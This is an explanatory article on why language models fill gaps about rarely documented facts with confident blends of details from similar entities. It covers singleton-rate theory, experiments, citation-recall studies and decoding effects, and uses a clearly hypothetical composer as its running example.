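# Why rare facts lead language models to confident composite answers, and how logs of sampled outputs show the pattern

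## What a confident composite answer is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using statistical patterns in the very large collection of documents it was trained on. When a user asks about something those documents barely mention, the model often still gives a fluent, specific answer, with details that belong to similar, better-known things. This is a *composite answer*, a false answer whose parts are plausible, and often true of something else, but do not belong together. The fact the model failed to supply is a *rare fact*, one that few or no training documents state, which researchers also call long-tail knowledge.

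Suppose there had been a minor Italian opera composer named Anselmo Tarvisi, who was born in Udine in 1803, studied with the cathedral organist, and wrote a one-act farce as his first opera. One local history records all this, and hardly anything else mentions him. A user asks a model for Tarvisi's birth year, birthplace, teacher and first opera. The model answers that Tarvisi was an Italian opera composer who was born in Bergamo in 1792, studied with Vincenzo Lavigna, and made his debut with *Adelson e Salvini*, which opened in Mantua in 1819.

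| Part of the answer | Status | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Italian opera composer | true | Tarvisi |
| 1792 | borrowed | Gioachino Rossini's birth year |
| Bergamo | borrowed | Gaetano Donizetti's birthplace |
| Vincenzo Lavigna | borrowed | Giuseppe Verdi's teacher in Milan |
| *Adelson e Salvini* | borrowed | Vincenzo Bellini's first opera |
| Mantua, 1819 | invented | nowhere; Bellini's opera opened in Naples in 1825 |

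Nothing in the reply looks odd, because the dates are compatible and *Adelson e Salvini* is a real opera. "Borrowed" here means only that a detail matches a fact about someone else, not that the model took it from there. Many people were born in 1792, so the output alone can't show that the year came from Rossini.

Real cases look the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer-science title with a university and a year: Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005, MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). It is hard to say whether any of these details belonged to someone else's thesis. Substitution is easier to see when the answer is a name. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written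 Text* (2026) examines 245 wrong model answers to a Japanese question set and reports many in which one name replaced another of the same type, as with Shinzo Abe and another former prime minister.

Most of the literature calls all this "hallucination", a word that also covers much else. The taxonomy in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) separates "conflation of facts", the merging of distinct pieces of information, from outright fabrication. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving "hallucination" for confident incorrectness and counting hedged replies separately. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

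Kim and colleagues also propose a test that is relevant to composites. The tester asks the same question in about ten phrasings, without adding hints. If any phrasing gets the right answer, the fact was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If every phrasing gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt, they call it confabulation. The Tarvisi answer could be either. The label also depends on how many phrasings the tester tries, since an eleventh can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion but can't do the reverse.

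### Four errors to keep apart from it

Repeating a common myth is a different problem from giving a composite answer. Many texts say that Antonio Salieri poisoned Mozart, and a model that repeats this has accurately reproduced false training data. Kalai and colleagues classify this as "garbage in, garbage out". Rarity doesn't cause the error, because the falsehood appears often in the data.

Outdated knowledge is information that used to be correct. A model's training data stop at some date, so the model may still name an opera house's music director after that person has left.

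Of these errors, misreading a supplied document most resembles a composite. A model given a programme note about two composers may credit one with the other's teacher. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied this in agents, which are models that call tools and gather information over several steps. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on telecom customer-service tasks, 54.1% of runs contained a claim that the evidence about the chosen item did not support, and in every such claim the value came from another item the agent had looked at. The output is a blend, like the Tarvisi answer, but the correct value was in the evidence. Only a record of what was in the model's context can distinguish the two cases.

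Finally, faulty reasoning is a mistake in getting from the facts to a conclusion, and it can happen even when no rare fact is missing. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and got 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

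These distinctions change how many hallucinations an audit counts. In two audits, about half the flagged items were not hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) breaks down 606 flagged instances into 284 true hallucinations, 235 mistakes by the checker, 50 differences between sources and 37 differences between versions of a guideline. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a working financial chatbot in Korea, for which experts reviewed 434 flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The other flags included outdated reference documents and badly handled attacks on the system.

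### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Decoding* is the procedure that picks one token from that distribution. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called *temperature*. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

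$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between candidates and high ones flatten them. Take the slot for Tarvisi's birthplace, pretend that only three cities are in the running and that each is a single token, and give them made-up scores:

| City | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamo | 2.0 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Naples | 1.5 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
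| Udine (correct) | 0.0 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

Greedy decoding returns Bergamo on every run. Sampling at temperature 1 returns the correct answer, Udine, about one time in thirteen, and an auditor who saw only one such output might conclude that the model knows the answer. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that these decoding settings apply after the model has computed its scores and do not change what it has learned.

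When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole string. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) average them instead in *Popular but Wrong*. Suppose "Bergamo" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.99. The second is high because the first token makes it easy to predict. The product is 0.56 and the average is 0.78, so averaging makes the same answer look much more certain.

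A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example answers, human preferences and rewards. Both stages affect *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose predicted chances of rain should match how often it rains. A calibrated model still makes errors. If the 57% for Bergamo came from a perfectly calibrated model, 43% of answers at that level would be wrong, and greedy decoding would still output them.

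A model can avoid a composite answer through *abstention*, a reply such as "I don't know" that gives no specific answer. A *hedge* ("possibly Bergamo, but I am not sure") still gives a specific answer, which a grader can mark right or wrong.

### Confident wording and high probability

"Confident" can describe an answer worded without hedges, as Kim and colleagues use the term, or an answer to which the model gives a high probability, which is what Ni and colleagues measure. When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers often ask the same question many times and see how much the answers agree.

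A model can easily word an answer confidently while giving it little probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a bare date with no sign of doubt, but getting three different dates in three attempts suggests that the model gave none of them much probability.

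*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures how closely the decisiveness of a claim's wording matches how consistently the model repeats the claim under resampling. A score of 1 means that wording tracks consistency perfectly, and 0.5 is what a model would get if its wording had no relation to its actual confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that even within one model, the same hedging phrase went with quite different levels of internal confidence from one dataset to the next. An audit that counts *confident errors* therefore has to state whether it means confident wording or high probability. The Tarvisi answer is worded confidently, but with only 57% for Bergamo, it is doubtful that it counts as confident in the second sense.

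### Measuring rarity

Ideally, researchers would count the training documents that state a given fact. But developers seldom publish their training data, and the same fact can be worded in many ways, so researchers use counts that are easier to get.

The most direct substitute is the number of times a name occurs in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. This was possible because the training data for OLMo, an open family of models, are public. The paper first removed ambiguous aliases, since a search for "us" does not reliably find the United States. Even a clean count covers only mentions, and a composer's name can appear in a thousand concert listings that don't include who taught him.

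Wikipedia page views are far easier to get, but they measure readership, whereas a model learns from text. Over all 2,000 items, Mozafari and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and mentions. Among the 200 least-mentioned items of each type, it fell to 0.10, and for people it was almost exactly zero. Some drop is expected in any narrow slice of a range, and the correlation among the 200 most-mentioned items was also lower, at 0.41. Still, page views are of very little use for judging which of two obscure composers is more obscure, which is the kind of comparison an audit of rare facts would need them for.

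Ni and colleagues measure how well known an entity is by its *sitelinks*, the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on it, though translating a page can raise this number without adding much to what a model reads. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* (2022) says popularity "cannot be measured directly" and tries several substitutes. One is the serial number of an entity's entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, on the theory that volunteers entered famous things first. For research papers, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) use citation counts in *HalluHard*, calling a paper niche if it has between 5 and 30 citations and well known if it has more than 1,000.

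All of these treat rarity as a property of a name, but it is a property of the fact. Verdi is a very famous composer, and countless pages give his birthplace, but the name of his first landlord in Milan may survive in one or two documents or none. *Co-occurrence* comes closer, because it counts the documents in which two names appear together. Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the birthplaces of basketball players. Where it answered wrongly, the correct cities were not obscure, with a median of 75 sitelinks, but the median number of Wikipedia articles naming both player and city was one. Co-occurrence was more strongly linked to correct answers than the fame of the subject or the fame of the answer was. It is still a proxy, because an article can mention Tarvisi and Udine together just because he once conducted there, and Wikipedia is only part of a model's training data.

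The kind of attribute also matters. *FactNet* (2026) tests models on 2,000 facts, 500 each about dates, relations, quantities and places. GPT-4o made most of its errors on dates and relations, which may be partly because some types allow more wrong values than others.

Theoretical work uses a stricter quantity, the *singleton rate*, which is the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data. It must be computed from those data or estimated. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, add a caveat about all such counts: a fact that is rare on the web can be elementary in materials science or contract law. Frequency matters because models tend to fabricate more as a concept gets rarer, which *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. But no single count can establish whether a particular fact is rare for a particular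 model.

### What a sampling log contains

A *sampling log* is a record of outputs drawn from a model. A usable log includes the full prompt, with any instructions the user does not see, the full reply, the exact model version, the decoding settings and the tools the model could use. It should also include any documents or search results the model received, because without them an answer blended from memory looks the same as one that came from misreading a page. Token probabilities are also useful if the provider supplies them.

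It is easy to forget to log which tools a model could use. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on questions about research papers. They judged 84.0% of the sampled claims to be hallucinated when web search was off and 29.6% when it was on. If a log mixed outputs from both set-ups without labelling them, its overall hallucination rate would not be accurate for either.

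One wrong answer, such as the one about Tarvisi, shows that the error can happen but not how often or where, because a model that fails on 5% of such questions and one that fails on 95% can both produce it on the first try. Several hundred outputs can show how often and where it happens if someone sorts them by *task type*, meaning what the prompt asks the model to do, such as explain a concept, write code, or supply a citation. For example, a log of 400 outputs, 100 from each of four task types, might contain 40 confident errors, an overall rate of 10%. If 31 of those errors were in the citation group and three were in each of the other groups, the split would be very unlikely to arise by chance from the same underlying rate in every group.

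Real differences between groups can be about as large. Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, without web search, and found that it hallucinated 33.5% of its claims on legal cases, 74.0% on medical guidelines and 75.3% on research questions. For coding, they measured the rate per reply instead of per claim and got 32.2%. The average of the four rates is 53.8%, which is more than 20 percentage points from each of them.

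## Why models fail to retain rare facts

A model may be unable to give Anselmo Tarvisi's birthplace because the local history that records it was missing from the training data, or because training on the book once was not enough for the model to recall the fact later. Researchers can use statistical theory to estimate how often a model will be asked for facts that were missing from its training data. For facts that were in the data but not retained, the best evidence comes from measuring how recall changes with the size of the model and the amount of writing on a topic.

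### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish *systematic* facts from *arbitrary* ones. One systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523, which anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell without having seen that pair before. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. This can't be worked out from a rule, so someone who hasn't read it can only guess.

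Birthdays are the usual example in this literature, since there are 365 possible dates (leaving out 29 February) and little else about a person helps to predict the right one. The capitals of countries are arbitrary too, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that models rarely get them wrong, because training data repeat each one many times. The problem therefore arises with facts that are both arbitrary and rare. Tarvisi's birthplace is only partly arbitrary. Knowing that he composed Italian operas makes Udine far more likely than Oslo, but it doesn't help to choose between Udine and Bergamo.

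### Estimating what the training data left out

Nobody can list the facts that a training set lacks, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the facts it contains, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about composers' birthplaces. Five give Verdi's, three give Rossini's, one gives Tarvisi's and one gives another forgotten composer's. If any one statement is removed, the remaining nine still contain its fact unless it was one of the last two. Two of the ten statements therefore give a fact found nowhere else in the set, so a fair guess is that an eleventh statement from the same source would have about a 20% probability of giving a new fact.

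The same reasoning works in general. Suppose each of *N* independent statements gives fact *i* with probability $p_i$. The expected probability that the next statement gives an unseen fact is the sum on the left below, and the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once is the sum on the right:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N} \qquad\qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

Matching terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$, which is almost exactly 1 for a rare fact. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on an older result that the two sums never differ by more than 1/*N*.

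The share on the right is the singleton rate, which Kalai and colleagues calculate by dividing by the number of training statements. Dividing by the number of different facts instead is an easy mistake and can give a very different figure. The ten statements above cover four composers, two of whom appear once, so the singleton rate is 20%, but dividing by the number of composers would give 50%.

### From missing facts to wrong answers

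In a training set with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which each concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, roughly one question in five will concern a birthday the model never saw. Even a model that perfectly remembers every birthday it saw can only guess at these. Nothing in training depended on an unseen birthday, so the supplementary proof treats it as if it were chosen at random after training ended. Any date the model guesses then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

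This calculation assumes that the model always answers, which a base model does because it is calibrated. The people who wrote the training documents knew the birthdays they wrote down. A model fitted to those documents gives dates about as often as they did, even for birthdays it has not learned. Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve this. If it replaces the date in one document out of ten, a calibrated model abstains on about one question in ten and still guesses the other birthdays it never saw.

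Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing how a model generates statements with how it classifies them as valid or invalid. They use a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For one person's birthday, that threshold is 1/364. The model can do no better than chance on people absent from its training data, so if statements about them make up 20% of the test, it misclassifies 10% of the whole test.

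Both kinds of missorting lead to errors in the model's output. The model is too likely to produce a false statement that sits above the threshold. When a true statement sits below it, a calibrated model must place the leftover probability elsewhere, and nearly all the other statements below the threshold are false. Together, the two effects give an error rate of at least about twice the missorting rate, which again gives the 20% figure.

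For arbitrary facts the exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often answers above the threshold turn up in the model's own output and how often they turn up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a small δ in a base model. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant would improve the model's score on its own training objective, so training would not yet have reached its optimum. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 agree with this: on multiple-choice questions the model was well calibrated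 before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

At *N* = 1,000, the term containing *N* is about 2.4, which makes the theorem's lower bound on the error rate negative and therefore uninformative. The 20% in the birthday example is thus an expected value based on the Good–Turing estimate, not a proven minimum. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million.

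### Limits of the bound

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, which the bound allows because the program's δ is large. The bound therefore makes errors unavoidable only for calibrated base models. Post-training can break the link between singletons and errors, although the usual ways of grading models discourage abstaining.

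The singletons themselves also don't have to come out wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper limit using an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data, even those that appear once, and guesses at random about everything else. Its error rate is also close to the singleton rate. Such an algorithm would give Tarvisi's birthplace correctly, having memorised it from the single local history. Its errors would be about composers with no document at all, and Tarvisi would matter only because the number of composers with one document indicates how many have none.

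The theorem also assumes that the training examples are true and drawn independently from a fixed source, that each fact has one wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. None of these assumptions holds for a real model. Kalai and colleagues expect false training data and unfamiliar questions to raise the error rate. Partial patterns should lower it, since a guess at an Italian composer's birthplace will be right more often than one time in 365. Auditors of rare facts usually break the last assumption on purpose, by asking about Tarvisi as often as about Verdi. Rare and unseen facts then make up much more of the test than of the training text, so the error rate can be well above the singleton rate.

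A larger training set would not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once. They add that in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

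Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether errors rise with the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with *bigram* models, simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 statements drawn from a pool in which some facts had many copies. They controlled the share of facts that appeared once by changing how unequal the numbers of copies were. Each trained model then generated 10,000 statements.

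As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the rate expected from the simple argument, but it is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, and they claim only that its direction is general. Bigram models also predict each item from only the one before it, so they can join the start of one film's record to the end of another's even when both films are common. A sample with more singletons usually contains more different films, which gives the model more chances to do this. Some of the errors may therefore come from this limit of bigram models.

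The researchers also fine-tuned four small transformer models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. (Transformers are the architecture behind current chatbots, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They then held the monofact rate fixed and deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. For T5-Small, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its level before the intervention, whereas it kept improving slowly in a run without the repetition.

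In GPT-2, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. This is consistent with the theory, which sets a lower limit on errors but doesn't predict which kinds of miscalibration will help. Miao and Kearns think that repetition, where it works, shifts probability to facts the model has already learned well. They also warn that the repeated facts may then appear in contexts where they don't belong.

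In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with much larger models in fields that do have patterns. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and edits to DNA sequences. For materials, a monofact was a combination of elements that appeared only once in the training set, and they set the monofact rate at eleven levels from 0% to 100%. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on materials held back from training, a higher rate led to more hallucinated formulas and more correct ones.

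Models can guess some unseen formulas correctly because chemistry is regular enough. If a guess has a probability *q* of being right, the model gets *q*/(1 − *q*) right answers for each wrong one. That is one right answer for each wrong one when *q* is 1/2, and one for every 364 wrong ones for birthdays, where *q* is 1/365. So a high singleton rate is harmful mainly where facts are arbitrary.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes over the same materials data, a higher monofact rate increased its calibration error and no longer made correct new answers more common.

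Both teams changed the frequency of facts directly, so their results are stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But they used small or specialised training sets, where a singleton is one example among thousands. In full-scale training, the one book about Tarvisi would be mixed in with trillions of words of other text.

### Facts the model saw and lost

Invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala say their bound does not explain them. Most publications appear in the training data more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the bound does not require a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have far more parameters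 (the numbers adjusted during training) than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to encode everything else the model learns.

Models fail to retain rare facts because of how training allocates their capacity. A model's parameters shift slightly with each batch of text, and Badhe and colleagues explain that the average shift towards a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact gets a few irregular updates, which later updates from common material can overwrite. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens than common ones, which weakens the training signal further. A single fact takes up little space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so a birthday needs a little over four parameters, not counting whatever links it to the right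 person.

By 2023, Kandpal and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues had found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities. Neither result gave a formula that combined frequency with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Predictable Confabulations*, using references as their test case.

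### Recall across 38 models

Smith and colleagues gave 38 models, counting variants of the same model separately, the same request for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The models produced 8,913 references in total. The topics ranged from very broad to very narrow. OpenAlex, an open index of research, lists about 5.9 million works on education and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The researchers used these counts to estimate how much the training data contained on each topic.

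The automated service SourceVerify searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of digital identifiers, then compared it with the best match field by field. The title and the identifier each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the venue 0.15 each. A match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, a field the service could not confirm 0, and a contradiction −1. Fields the model left out did not count.

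Consider a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier. Its score is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 - 0.15}{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15} = 0.60$$

Negative totals were scored as zero. Another language model, Kimi K2, rated the work's relevance to the topic (1 for relevant, 0.5 for partly relevant, 0 for not relevant). The reference's *quality* was the product of the two scores.

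The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, so it is important that human reviewers checked the service's results. They rated 288 of the references, and the reported agreement figures leave out the lead author's own ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the reviewers on 94.4% of ratings. All 17 disagreements were real papers that it had failed to confirm, so the scores are more likely to understate recall than to exaggerate it. If papers on obscure topics are harder for the service to find, though, these errors would also make the effect of topic frequency look larger than it is.

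For the main analysis Smith and colleagues used the 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. These had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and came from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The researchers fitted this curve to the 384 combinations of model and topic:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

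*P* is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, since the formula gives sensible values only in that unit, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. The benefit of a tenfold increase in either variable therefore depends on where the model starts:

| Starting quality | With a model ten times as large | With ten times as many works on the topic |
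|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

On these figures, a topic would need more than a thousand times as much literature to gain as much as it would from a model ten times larger.

The curve explains 60% of the variance, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. Smith and colleagues also report that the fit rises to 74–94% within individual families, but those figures come from lines fitted to model size alone, with only three to six models per family, and a line can easily fit so few points closely. Much of the remaining variation seems to come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which has the same number of parameters, had an average of 0.05.

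The link with topic frequency extends beyond the 16 dense models. Quality was higher on better-covered topics for 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The meaning of this link is less clear, because *S* counts the works on a topic, whereas the theory is about how often the training data repeat each fact. A model asked to name ten works also has far fewer right answers to find when a topic has only 32. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* mixes these factors.

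A separate analysis used citation counts, which more closely reflect how often individual facts appear. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the larger ones recalled less-cited papers. Larger models evidently retain rarer facts, and the number of right answers available can't easily explain this pattern. But the models selected which papers to list, and presumably listed those they could recall most reliably, so an auditor who asks for a particular obscure paper should expect worse results.

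Recall also deteriorates gradually as models get smaller. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama base model and could not verify 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and 42%. The remaining references included real papers with a wrong year, venue or co-author. The smallest models recalled little more than a template. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

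Fixing the problem through scale alone would be expensive. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are only rough indications because they extrapolate far beyond the study's largest dense model, which has 405 billion parameters.

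### Overlapping representations

To explain why size and frequency should combine in this way, Smith and colleagues turn to *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Picture each concept as an arrow of length 1 in a space with *N* dimensions. At most *N* arrows can all be at right angles to one another. Any more than that and some must overlap, so that reading one concept picks up a little of the others. For two arrows pointing in random directions, the square of the overlap averages 1/*N*, so the overlap itself is typically about 1/√*N*. On this account a model recalls a fact when

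$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *f* is how often the fact appears in the training data and *s* is the strength of its signal, which grows with *f*.

The interference is 0.02 in a model with *N* = 2,500 and 0.01 in one with *N* = 10,000. If Verdi's birthplace has a signal of 0.5 and Tarvisi's has a signal of 0.015 (both numbers are made up), both models recall Verdi's birthplace, but only the larger one recalls Tarvisi's. This would explain why extra size helps with rare facts after it has stopped making much difference to common ones.

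Reducing interference by widening a model takes many more parameters. Smith and colleagues cite a measurement by Liu and colleagues that a model's parameter count grows roughly as its width (the number of dimensions in its internal representations) to the power 2.52. Going from a width of 2,500 to 10,000 therefore takes about 33 times as many parameters and only halves the interference. Smith and colleagues think that a model's depth probably provides some room too, in which case the same improvement would take fewer parameters.

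The figure 1/√*N* is the overlap with a single competitor. If 100 unrelated facts are active at once, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total is typically about ten times as large. In the model with *N* = 10,000, the total is 0.1, which is enough to lose Tarvisi's birthplace again. Smith and colleagues accept that the number and strength of the competitors matter, and offer 1/√*N* only as a typical scaling. Badhe and colleagues describe theoretical work in which rare features are assigned the directions that overlap most, so they face more interference than common ones.

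Smith and colleagues call their curve "motivated by but not derived from" superposition. It assumes three power laws that they cannot test separately with their data, and they accept that other forms could also fit. They did not examine the internals of any model. The direct evidence for overlap comes from Liu and colleagues, who examined four families of open models and found that squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/width. The measured relationship between recall, model size and topic frequency would still hold if the superposition account were wrong.

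A model can also retain a faint trace of a fact that never shows up in a sampling log. Badhe and colleagues point out that common decoding methods discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. *Nucleus sampling*, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the total set at 90% and the earlier probabilities for Tarvisi's birthplace at temperature 1, it keeps Bergamo (57%) and Naples (35%) and drops Udine (8%). Udine, the right answer, would then never appear, however many outputs the auditor drew.

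## How a missing fact is replaced by a blend of related ones

A model that has retained nothing about Anselmo Tarvisi can still give high scores to a few Italian cities when a user asks for his birthplace, because the answer should be a place and the words "Italian opera composer" make Italian cities more likely. The city that best fits the rest of the sentence scores highest. The same process produces his birth year, teacher and first opera. Each of the four is a *slot*, a position in the answer that needs a particular type of detail, and greedy decoding fills it with the highest-scoring candidate. This process doesn't require the four details to belong to the same person.

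A model can almost always supply the right type of detail, such as a recent date, even when it lacks the fact itself. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 citations from four models and checked them against two scholarly databases. One set of prompts asked only for papers from a recent range of years, with a median span of five. At most 2.6% of any model's citations had a date outside the range, but the share that the checking software could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The software left around half of the citations undecided, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

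### Four guesses in one sentence

Take composers who are somewhat better documented than Tarvisi, and suppose that a model's top candidate is right 60% of the time for the birth year, 50% for the birthplace, 70% for the teacher and 50% for the first opera. If the slots succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$$

or about one in ten. The chance that all four are wrong is only 3%, so 86.5% of the answers mix right and wrong details. The user sees one fluent sentence that reads like a single recollection, because the grammar is the same whether the details come from one life or from four. Checking a single detail doesn't help much. If the teacher turns out to be right, the chance that the other three details are right as well is still only 15%.

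In real outputs, the slots tend to be right together. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, and checked each field separately. When Qwen2.5-32B had to list five references at a time, it got the authors right in 16.0% of them, the title in 45.8%, the year in 43.0%, the venue in 39.8% and the DOI (a paper's digital identifier) in 54.9%. If these fields were independent, 0.7% of references would be right in all five, but 10.5% were, about 15 times as many. The checking software looked up the DOI first, so it may have accepted a genuine DOI attached to the wrong paper, but leaving out that field raises the expected figure only to 1.3%.

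The model probably reproduces some references to well-known papers whole and assembles the others piece by piece. Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate and that accuracy then dropped sharply. That would make sense if the model first listed the papers it had learned best and then kept going until it reached the number requested.

They also looked for signs of error inside the model using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. Given one right entry and one wrong one from the field it was trained on, a probe ranked the pair correctly 81–92% of the time. On other fields, its accuracy was 46–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the idea that errors in different fields have different causes. But a probe trained only on authors' names might fail on the digits of a DOI even if both kinds of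 error had the same cause, because it wasn't trained on digits.

### How one wrong detail leads to others

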